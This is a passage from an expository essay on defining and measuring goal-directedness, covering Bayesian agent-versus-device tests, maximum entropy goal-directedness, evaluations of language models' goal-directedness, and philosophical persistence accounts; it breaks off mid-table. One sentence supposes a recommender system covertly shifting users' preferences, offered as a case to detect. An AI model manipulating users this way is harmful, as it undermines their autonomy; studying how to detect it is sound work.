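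Some later philosophers have taken real patterns in a more realist direction. McAllister notes that James Ladyman and Don Ross (2007) made them part of a version of structural realism, the view that science tells us about the structure of the world. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that it remains unclear how much of a realist Dennett's account makes him, and proposes a stricter test. The test measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a particular pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short computer program can interpret it that way.

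The chess computer in the Game of Life would presumably pass, because one short set of instructions could translate its cells into moves for any game it played. To interpret a sandstorm as having played the same game, someone would have to write a table afterwards that matched each arrangement of the grains with a move. That table would have to be as long as the record of the game, and it would contain all the information about the chess.

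## Formal measures built on prediction

Dennett held that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is the best way to predict what it does, but he gave no formula for comparing predictions. Computer scientists have since proposed several. Orseau and colleagues compare the hypothesis that a system pursues a goal with the hypothesis that it follows a rule without one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal hypothesis with the hypothesis that the system acts at random. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still treats a precise definition of a goal as an open problem.

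### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. An *agent* is a utility function together with a policy that comes close to maximising it.

An observer doesn't know which device or which agent she may be watching, so she takes a weighted average over each family. If *x* stands for the inputs so far and *y* for the outputs,

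M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x) for devices, and M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x) for agents.

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device *d* would produce those outputs, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that a near-optimal pursuer of the utility function *u* would. The weights express how plausible she found each device or goal beforehand, and they add up to 1 within each family. With equal priors for the two families, Bayes' rule gives

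P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)].

The researchers tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead. That makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion rules that choose one move for each. A device may sometimes depart from its rule. The agent family has only four goals, one for each balloon. An agent takes a best step towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know how reliable the agent is, she averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

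Suppose, for example, that the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps that way across empty squares, with the red balloon straight ahead and the other three behind. An agent that wants the red balloon would do this with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. Red is one of four equally likely goals and the others contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. A device meets the same situation ten times and could have any set of probabilities for the four moves. Averaging the probability of ten moves right over all such sets gives (3! × 10!) / 13!, or 1/286. The odds that the triangle is an agent are therefore about 286 to 44, or 6.5 to 1.

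Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods, which are lower when a family predicts the path better. A difference of 1 between the two families multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring family by about 2.7, and a difference of 6.9 by about 1,000.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Resulting odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
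| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |
| Changed goal on the way, if agents can switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| The same path, if agents cannot switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | About a trillion to 1 for a device |

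The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed gets higher odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon, because its path was longer and harder to find and so provided more evidence. The odds express how confident an observer should be that she is watching an agent, not how well or how single-mindedly the agent pursues its goal.

Neither family predicts the random path well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would produce a figure of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than both. The device family includes this rule, but it also includes many worse ones, which worsen its average. The formula allows only two answers, so the random walker counts as a device by a narrow margin, with a probability of 0.92.

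The last two rows concern a single path, on which the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. Like Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, Orseau and colleagues consider agents that can change their goal. Such agents drop their current goal at step *t* with probability 1/(t + 1), and they predict the path far better than any device does. When no changes occur, allowing for them adds little to the agent figure, at most about 4.6 at step 100.

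### The prior and the list of goals

In the ten-step example, the agent hypothesis did well partly because the observer considered few goals. If she had listed 100 goals, only one of which lay ahead, M_g would have been about 1/100 × 1/11, or 1/1,100, and the odds would have been nearly 4 to 1 for a device. With the shorter list, the agent hypothesis also does well for some things that nobody wants to call agents. If the grid were turned on its side, so that right became down, the same ten steps could be those of a stone falling towards a red balloon.

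The classification depends on which goals are on the list as much as on how many there are. The triangle that ran in circles counted as a device because circling doesn't bring it to any of the balloons. But a utility function in this framework can depend on the whole history, so the observer could add a fifth goal of continuing around that circle in the same direction. An agent with this goal would take the right step every time, and M_g would be at least 1/5 × 1/26, or 1/130. The agent figure would fall from 37.48 to about 4.9, well below the device figure of 18.01, so the clearest example of a device would be classified as an agent even though its movement was the same.

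An observer might try to avoid such choices by listing every possible device. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version in which the devices are all possible computer programs, each with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. This prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed, favours simple rules such as "keep going". But some of the programs work out the best action for a goal and then take it. They need planning instructions, which are the same length whatever the goal is. If these instructions took 20 bits, describing an agent as a device would never take more than about 20 extra bits, so the odds in favour of an agent could not rise much above 2²⁰ (about a million) to 1, however long the observer watched.

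One way round this is a *speed prior*, which also gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. A device that plans then loses weight for the time its calculations take, while the agent hypothesis is not penalised for its planning. Orseau and colleagues note that everything might now look like an agent, and suggest compensating by lowering the weight of each goal, for example from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. The system's behaviour does not determine how large this correction should be.

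"Agents and Devices" treats the probability that a system is an agent as subjective, since it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. With enough evidence, observers who consider the same devices and goals will usually come to agree.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better someone can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random. A bad chess player still wants to win, so the measure has to include predictions of how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence.

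They get this from *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

With two options, the entropy is 0 if one is certain, 0.50 if the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent, and ln 2, or 0.69, if they are equal. According to the *principle of maximum entropy*, someone who knows only one fact about a choice should expect the most unpredictable behaviour consistent with that fact, because expecting anything more definite would add an assumption.

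Here the one fact is the system's average score under the utility function. For each achievable average, MacDermott and colleagues choose the highest-entropy policy that achieves it. These policies range from the worst possible, through random behaviour, to the best possible. For a single decision, they choose in the same way as the noisily rational agents in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model of inverse planning. The policies' reliability β can take any value, and is negative for those that do worse than chance.

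*Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the score of whichever member of this family best predicts the system's policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln (1/n_D) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, each with n_D options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm is high when π′ gives a high probability to the choices the system makes. The second logarithm is the score for predicting that all the options are equally likely.

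In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the policy that predicts it best also does so 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the MEG for the mouse that succeeds four times out of five is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and gets the maximum, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, while one that moves at random gets 0. The first mouse gets only a little over a quarter of the maximum.

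These numbers also measure evidence. Over ten runs, the 80 per cent mouse would produce an average log likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the noisy cheese-seeker over a random walker, or odds of about 7 to 1.

### Three properties and an oddity

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG does not change if someone multiplies the utility function by any number except zero or adds a constant to it. This matters because the numbers are arbitrary. Giving 2 for cheese and −2 for no cheese represents the same preference as 1 and −1. An older method, which puts the utilities straight into the formula for noisy choice, lacks this property. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log probability is −0.13 with the smaller numbers and −0.018 with the larger ones, so doubling the utilities would make the same mouse seem more goal-directed.

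They also prove that MEG is never below 0 and never above the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, where n_D is the number of options at decision D. A system that acts at random scores 0, and one that follows the only optimal policy scores the maximum. The maximum rises with the size of the task, from ln 2, or about 0.69, for one choice between two options to 20 ln 4, or about 27.7, for twenty moves with four possible directions each. One system may therefore score higher than another only because it had more opportunities to display its goal.

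They also show that a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot influence. For example, a mouse will not count as pursuing any particular weather tomorrow, however regularly it moves.

Because the rule about multiplying also covers negative numbers, a utility function that rewards getting the cheese always gets the same score as one that rewards missing it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese every time therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, as high as a mouse that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues reply that they are measuring how unlikely it is that a system's results are an accident, and a mouse that always misses the cheese is no more likely to be doing so by chance than one that always reaches it. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. That would fit everyday judgement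 better, because most people would say that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese wants to avoid it.

A falling stone is a harder case. If someone describes each stage of its fall as a choice among four directions and rewards it for reaching the ground quickly, its movement is always the best option and it gets the maximum score. The device test can at least compare this goal with the rule "always move down", and would select the rule if it had a longer list of goals or a prior that favours simple rules. MEG compares the goal only with random movement, and a stone's fall is not random, so the person who builds the model has to decide that a stone doesn't make decisions.

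### When the goal is unknown

An observer often doesn't know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender system suspected of influencing its users' preferences in some unknown way. MEG is then the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. For the mouse, if all that matters is whether it gets the cheese, the class contains only three substantively different possibilities: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers missing it, or is indifferent.

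The observer still has to choose what the utility function may depend on. If she lets it depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. If she leaves out what the system is actually pursuing, the score may be far too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, which the system may still have.

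They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. An observer who wants to know whether a system is pursuing an outcome next week can therefore look for signs that it is pursuing the nearer outcome tomorrow. But she can't tell from the score whether the system is pursuing tomorrow's outcome for its own sake.

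The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner, the goal square is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top edge between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind pushes the system one extra square up. It gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, researchers made the best policy depart from its preferred move more and more often, and MEG fell, as it should. With a noise setting of 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that a search could find. At 0.9, both were close to zero. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, because the best policy without any noise scored 37.8. The cliff probably explains this. The policies that MEG uses for comparison avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas the noisy policy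 was as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a system can lose most of its score by making mistakes that are unlikely under MEG's model of imperfect agents.

In the other experiment, they made the task easier by adding more goal squares.

| Number of goal squares along each edge | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
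| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more policies do well, a system's success is weaker evidence that it is trying to succeed, so the score for the true reward mostly fell. The other score stayed high because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that policy better than the true reward does. MEG therefore gives a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the experimenters set.

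In the first row, the search found a score of only 34.3, even though the true reward gives 37.8 and the highest score in a class cannot be lower than the score of any of its members. The researchers used a neural network to represent the possible utility functions, and they warn that such a search may miss the best one. Calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

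### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that MEG does not distinguish trying to reach a goal from being able to reach it. They change the mouse example in three ways.

Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that can't get any cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as a determined search. They conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed towards anything beyond its influence. MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent scores 0 for anything it can't influence, so the mouse gets 0 for cheese whatever it does. That answers the objection as far as the score is concerned, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score possible here, so all behaviours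 are still equally goal-directed.

A score of 0 may be too low. Anyone who watches a hungry mouse sniff around an empty maze will say that it is looking for cheese, and will usually be right. The same is true of a mouse that keeps running after someone has removed the cheese without its noticing. MEG can score either mouse above 0 only if the observer also includes situations in which there is cheese to find.

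Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move, so the best behaviour and random behaviour are again the same. They allow that the influence condition may already deal with this case, and it does. If the stone has only one option, its maximum score is ln 1, which is 0. If it is credited with choices that don't affect its position, it cannot influence the outcome and also scores 0. This gives the right answer for a stone lying in a maze, but not for the falling stone.

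In the last case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the influence condition helps depends on how one formalises the example and what counts as affecting the utility. The mouse does affect something, since it can choose its route.

The proof is more helpful here than the wording of the condition. It shows that all policies have the same expected utility, so the comparison family contains only random behaviour. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, all policies have the same expected utility even when the mouse can choose its route, and MEG is 0. If the utility also rewards getting there quickly, some policies do better than others, and a mouse that heads straight for the hole can get a positive score. That seems right, because heading straight for the hole is some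 evidence that the mouse wants to be there. Rajcic and Søgaard are correct that the answer depends on the formalisation, but each formalisation gives a definite and fairly sensible answer.

These cases therefore weaken MEG less than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, although the mouse in the empty maze remains a difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard also conclude more broadly that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and they support this with further arguments about how finely to describe a goal and about systems that respond to one another.

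### Capability and willingness

A mouse may fail to reach the cheese because it doesn't care about cheese or because it has a poor sense of smell. MEG gives a low score in both cases. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes by measuring how much of its ability a system uses. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this method might also avoid their problem cases.

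Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness on a task as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's capabilities − random performance).

A system that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a system that does no better than chance scores 0. But in Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, the best possible performance is the same as random performance, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0 and the score is undefined.

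The researchers tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks it was given. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error. To find out how accurately a model could measure, the researchers asked it to estimate the height of a single block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. A model's score was its gain in height over random towers, divided by the simulated builder's gain. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17 cm and the model's 16.5 cm, the model would score 1.5/2, or 0.75.

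A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the models also had to build the towers, while random events disrupted some of their actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them. A fourth combined the earlier tasks. Most models fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results on the tasks that involved measuring were too imprecise to show whether they fell short.

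Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The longer text involved in a larger task did not fully explain the difference. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to do the whole task on their own. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not come close to a full score.

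The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and this order largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports the general approach with a mathematical model that separates what a system can do from what it is inclined to do. Including inclinations such as risk aversion improved predictions of how well systems performed.

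Calling the shortfall a lack of willingness requires some assumptions. The model must understand how the small tasks fit together, since otherwise its problem may be poor planning. Judging from the records, the models nearly always understood this. The model must also be about as willing to do a small task as it ever is. But it may have other goals, because developers may train it to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early for this reason is putting one goal ahead of another, much as an animal looking for food also tries to save energy. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so they don't have to find out what its goal is. Anyone watching a mouse does have to find that out, and it is the harder part of the problem.

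Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found signs of such a competing influence. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect its performance. But when they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress.

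They also considered that the model may have failed because it represented the grid incorrectly. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and checked the model's mistaken moves against this reconstruction. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Someone who looked only at the real grid would have counted all of these moves as failures to pursue the goal.

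That figure probably exaggerates how many mistakes come from false beliefs. Two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so some wrong moves will fit the reconstruction by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced a blurred picture of the goal's location to a single square. Altering the model's internal activity at one layer did not change its behaviour, so they have yet to show that the picture they reconstructed guides its moves.

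## Goals as persistence under disturbance

An observer who looks for a goal by comparing predictions must first choose which goals to compare. Those who think goals are an objective feature of behaviour have tried to avoid this choice by watching what a system does when something gets in its way.

William James gave the classic example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both go straight to their target if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs over it or finds a way round. Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path to reach it, whereas the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks them.

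Romeo would go round the wall whether or not anyone was trying to predict him. Nozick's Martians, who know all the physics, could build the same wall and would see the same detour. If having a goal means behaving like this, whether something has one doesn't depend on the observer.

Philosophers later separated two properties in James's example. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines them without mentioning wants or minds. A system has *persistence* with respect to an outcome if it adjusts to stay on course for that outcome after any disturbance within a certain range. A disturbance is anything that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A system has *plasticity* if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. A falcon has both, because it flies to its prey from wherever it starts and changes course if the prey moves. So does the human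 body, which keeps its temperature near 37°C in warm and cold surroundings and recovers from a sudden chill.

### Feedback and its successors

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow popularized the idea in a short 1943 paper. They explained persistence by *negative feedback*, in which a system detects how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship keeps correcting its course until it reaches the ship, whereas a snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim along the way.

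A simple calculation shows how feedback works and how it can fail. Suppose that a machine is 8 cm to the right of its target, and that at each step it moves back by *k* times its distance from the target. After *n* steps its distance is

8(1 − *k*)ⁿ cm.

If *k* is 0.5, the distances are 4, 2 and 1 cm, and the machine closes in. If *k* is 2.5, they are −12, 18 and −27 cm, so it overshoots further each time. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called this undamped feedback and compared it to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands may swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills.

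Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) described the match between a system and its surroundings more generally. When an automatic gun tracks an aeroplane, for example, the aeroplane's course determines both where it will be in ten seconds and where the gun points. If the aeroplane had taken a different course, both would have changed, and the shell would still have hit. Sommerhoff called this match *directive correlation*. R. B. Braithwaite (1953) focused on plasticity, which he measured by the range of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal. Observers learn this range mainly from earlier trials.

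Ernest Nagel combined persistence and plasticity in work published in 1961 and 1977. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes his standard example, in which the body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. Nagel wanted a definition that applied equally to people, to organisms without intentions and to machines. On his view, a system has its goal because of how its parts work together now, regardless of its history. A device assembled by accident could therefore have a goal, and a designed one could have a goal its designer never wanted. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a weapon that turns out to pursue innocent people.

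A goal in this sense can differ from a function. The philosopher Larry Wright (1973) discussed freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experimenters can use lamps to show that the plankton move to keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright took to be the goal of the movement. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks avoiding predators is a likelier function, but he agrees that a goal and a function can differ.

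The biologist Ernst Mayr accepted that feedback often helps organisms reach an end, but thought it only made them more precise. He held that a process has a goal because an evolved program starts and guides it. Okasha notes that Nagel objected partly because observers cannot see such a program, and replies that this confuses what a goal is with how people detect one.

### Keeping out the ball in the bowl

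A ball in a bowl also seems to have persistence and plasticity, since it returns to the bottom from any side. So does a pendulum with a little friction, which comes to rest at its lowest point. Nagel did not want to count either as goal-directed, so he borrowed Sommerhoff's further requirement that the variables controlling the outcome be independent, or "orthogonal". This means that at a starting moment any value of one could occur with any value of the other.

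In a room with a thermostat, the temperature and the state of the boiler meet this condition. When the room is at 15°C, the laws of physics allow the boiler to be either on or off. It comes on because somebody has connected it to a thermostat. If somebody cuts the wire, the room can be cold while the boiler stays off.

For a pendulum, the two variables are its displacement and the force that brings it back. If *m* is the mass of the bob, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle from the vertical, that force is

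*F* = −*mg* sin θ.

When the bob is at 10 degrees, the restoring force is about 17 per cent of its weight and cannot be anything else. No wire connects the displacement to the force, so the connection cannot be cut. The same is true of the ball, whose position in the bowl determines the force that pushes it towards the bottom.

Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", and its results do depend on which variables one picks. A pendulum can pass through any point at any speed, so its position and speed are independent, and it would qualify if speed counted as the controlling variable. In many thermostats, physical law determines how far a metal strip bends at each temperature, so a critic could say that the temperature and the strip are not independent. Nagel's defender has to say that the force, rather than the speed, does the compensating in the pendulum, and that the strip is part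 of the connection between the temperature and the boiler. This is reasonable, because a thermostat, unlike a pendulum, has a separate part that one can disconnect or rewire. But one must already know which part does the correcting before applying the test.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed towards a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that almost anything ends up in some definite relation to something else. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree would qualify. Requiring persistence answers this objection, because a stone stopped by a fence higher up the hill would not go around it to reach the tree.

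Taylor also pointed out that people pursue things that don't exist or are somewhere else. A man can grope in the dark for matches that are not in the room. No signal from the matches guides him, whereas a torpedo can correct its course only while it detects sound from a ship. Taylor concluded that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief about how to get it.

Israel Scheffler (1963) developed the same problem using the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole when no mouse comes out. Braithwaite's account relies on past successes, so it has trouble with goals that a system rarely or never reaches. Without the requirement of success, an observer can't tell which goal to attribute, because the cat's crouching fits both the hypothesis that it is waiting for a mouse and the hypothesis that it is waiting for a bird.

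A machine that keeps overshooting its target never settles on it, but an observer could work out where the target is because the machine reverses direction each time it passes. A cat waiting for a mouse to come out gives the observer less to go on, because it stays still and makes no corrections. Anyone who defines goals by persistence therefore has to consider what the cat *would* have done. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, and if the mouse had dodged, the cat would have turned.

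Scheffler anticipated this reply. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, although it was not waiting for cream. So knowing what a cat would go after is not enough to identify the goal of what it is doing now.

### The parallel with fragility

Tugby argues that this reply faces the same difficulties as attempts to define *dispositions*, properties such as fragility or solubility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so philosophers tried to define a fragile glass as one that would break if somebody struck it. Other philosophers found three kinds of counterexample, and Tugby finds versions of each in the debate about goals.

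| Difficulty | Example with a disposition | Example with a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A *fink* removes the property at the moment of the test | A device cuts the power to a live wire as soon as a conductor touches it | The owner offers salmon when the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse |
| An *antidote* leaves the property in place but blocks its effect | Boron rods stop a pile of uranium from starting a chain reaction | Shadows cast by the prey disorientate a bird that is trying to catch it |
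| A *mimicker* produces the effect without the property | A tough foam dish squeaks when struck, and someone who hates the noise tears it up | A bird that is trying to kill its prey only ever wounds it |

David Lewis proposed a way to exclude finks, and Tugby's version for goals asks what would happen if the cat kept the relevant psychological and physical properties long enough to catch the mouse. This handles the case of the salmon, but not shadows or a bird that always misses. One could add the condition that nothing gets in the way, but nobody can list everything that might. If an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the outcome, the definition only means that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

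One possible repair is to require the effect in a suitable proportion of cases, as David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed for dispositions. A cat that would catch the mouse on most occasions could then have that as a goal, even if it occasionally went after a piece of salmon instead. This fits Braithwaite's measure of plasticity and makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. But it doesn't help with the bird that always misses, or with the cream, which the cat would go after on most occasions when cream appeared.

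Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no such definition can work. He suggests treating a goal as a real property, or *power*, that explains how a system would behave, instead of defining it by that behaviour. A power points towards a particular result even if the result never occurs, so a cat at an empty hole is no longer a problem. But Tugby admits that impossible goals may still cause trouble, and that most or all powers might count as goals if a power needed only a little persistence and plasticity. An observer would also still have to investigate how the cat would behave to find out which power it had.

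### Fields, markers and mistakes

The biologist Daniel McShea (2012) explains persistence by a larger field that surrounds a goal-directed system and guides it. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient that extends well beyond its body. If a current knocks it sideways, it is usually still inside the gradient and can turn towards the food from its new position. The size of the field explains why the bacterium can start from many places and recover from many disturbances, and why it loses its way if the current carries it out of the gradient.

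A ball in a bowl seems to qualify on this view, because gravity acts on it wherever it is. Gunnar Babcock (2023), who builds on McShea's work, accepts that goal-directedness occurs throughout non-living nature. A harder case for McShea is a mouse that remembers where it saw cheese and runs there after the cheese and its smell are gone, so that no field from the cheese is guiding it. McShea has suggested that a want is a larger process inside the brain that directs smaller ones, but this moves the explanation from the surroundings into the animal.

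Defining goals as persistence also leaves out the idea that behaviour can go wrong. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that a goal-directed action must happen when, and only when, it is required. They focus on survival goals, such as supplying the body's tissues with enough nutrition. They argue that an animal starts and stops an action in response to *markers* of what it needs, rather than to the goal itself. For example, it stops eating when its stomach feels full, long before its body has used most of the food.

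A lamp can make the plankton change their depth when nothing else in the water has changed, so an experimenter who tests for persistence will find that they keep the light around them constant. If light is only a marker for danger, she has mistaken the marker for the goal. To correct this, she would have to know how the movement affects the plankton's survival, which she can't learn from the movement alone.

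A University of Reading research group's project page, *Our Research*, presents the capacity to make mistakes as a key sign of life, because things that only follow physical laws cannot make them. A ball that stops on a ledge has not made a mistake, but a thermostat seems to make one if a hot lamp beside it causes it to turn off the boiler in a freezing room. Arguably, this mistake matters only to the people in the room, since the thermostat needs nothing. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, discusses this long-standing contrast between organisms, whose purposes seem to be their own, and artefacts, whose purposes come from outside. He argues that cybernetics and evolutionary biology both based their models of purpose on artefacts.

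### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a modern account of persistence that doesn't require the observer to identify a part that makes the corrections. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set, its *target set*, and continues to do so after disturbances. For builders working from a blueprint, the basin contains the arrangements of people and materials from which they could still build the house, and the target set contains those in which the house stands as drawn. If somebody removes a wall, the builders replace it.

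Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

If *x* is 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates continue to rise towards 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3, the next one is 2.916, and they fall towards 1.414. But overwriting it with −1 sends it to −1.414, and 100 makes the estimates grow until the program fails. Flint therefore overstates how robust the program is when he describes the basin as including every number the computer can store. The program does tend towards 1.414, but only from some estimates, and Flint himself says that every such tendency has limits.

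Moving billiard balls do not form an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because the water only stays where it started, and a drop placed outside would not return. A ball in a valley does qualify, though only weakly. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but it cannot get past a barrier, whereas a robot designed to bring the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint therefore accepts a scale on which the ball and the robot differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome, while Nagel wanted to exclude the ball.

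Flint also asks how easily one could change the system's target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley, but no tiny change would make the ball roll there by itself. A slight turn of a thermostat's dial likewise gives the room a new temperature to return to. This criterion captures much of what Nagel wanted from independent variables, and it is easier to test.

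The drawback of Flint's definition is that it assigns the goal to the whole system. A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese together tend towards configurations in which the mouse has eaten the cheese. Flint thinks it often makes no sense to ask which part of a system is doing the optimizing. A tree, for example, grows towards its full height and recovers after losing branches, but no part of it pursues this end while the rest is acted upon. This seems right for trees. But most people would say that the goal of eating the cheese belongs to the mouse and not to the maze, and Flint's definition doesn't make that distinction.

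### Agents that would have acted differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to find which part of a system has the goal. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To test for this, an experimenter changes how actions lead to results, lets the system learn about the change, and sees whether it chooses differently.

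In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ice is slippery, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

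If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes the ice, the usual place of the cheese, or both.

| Chance of moving the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
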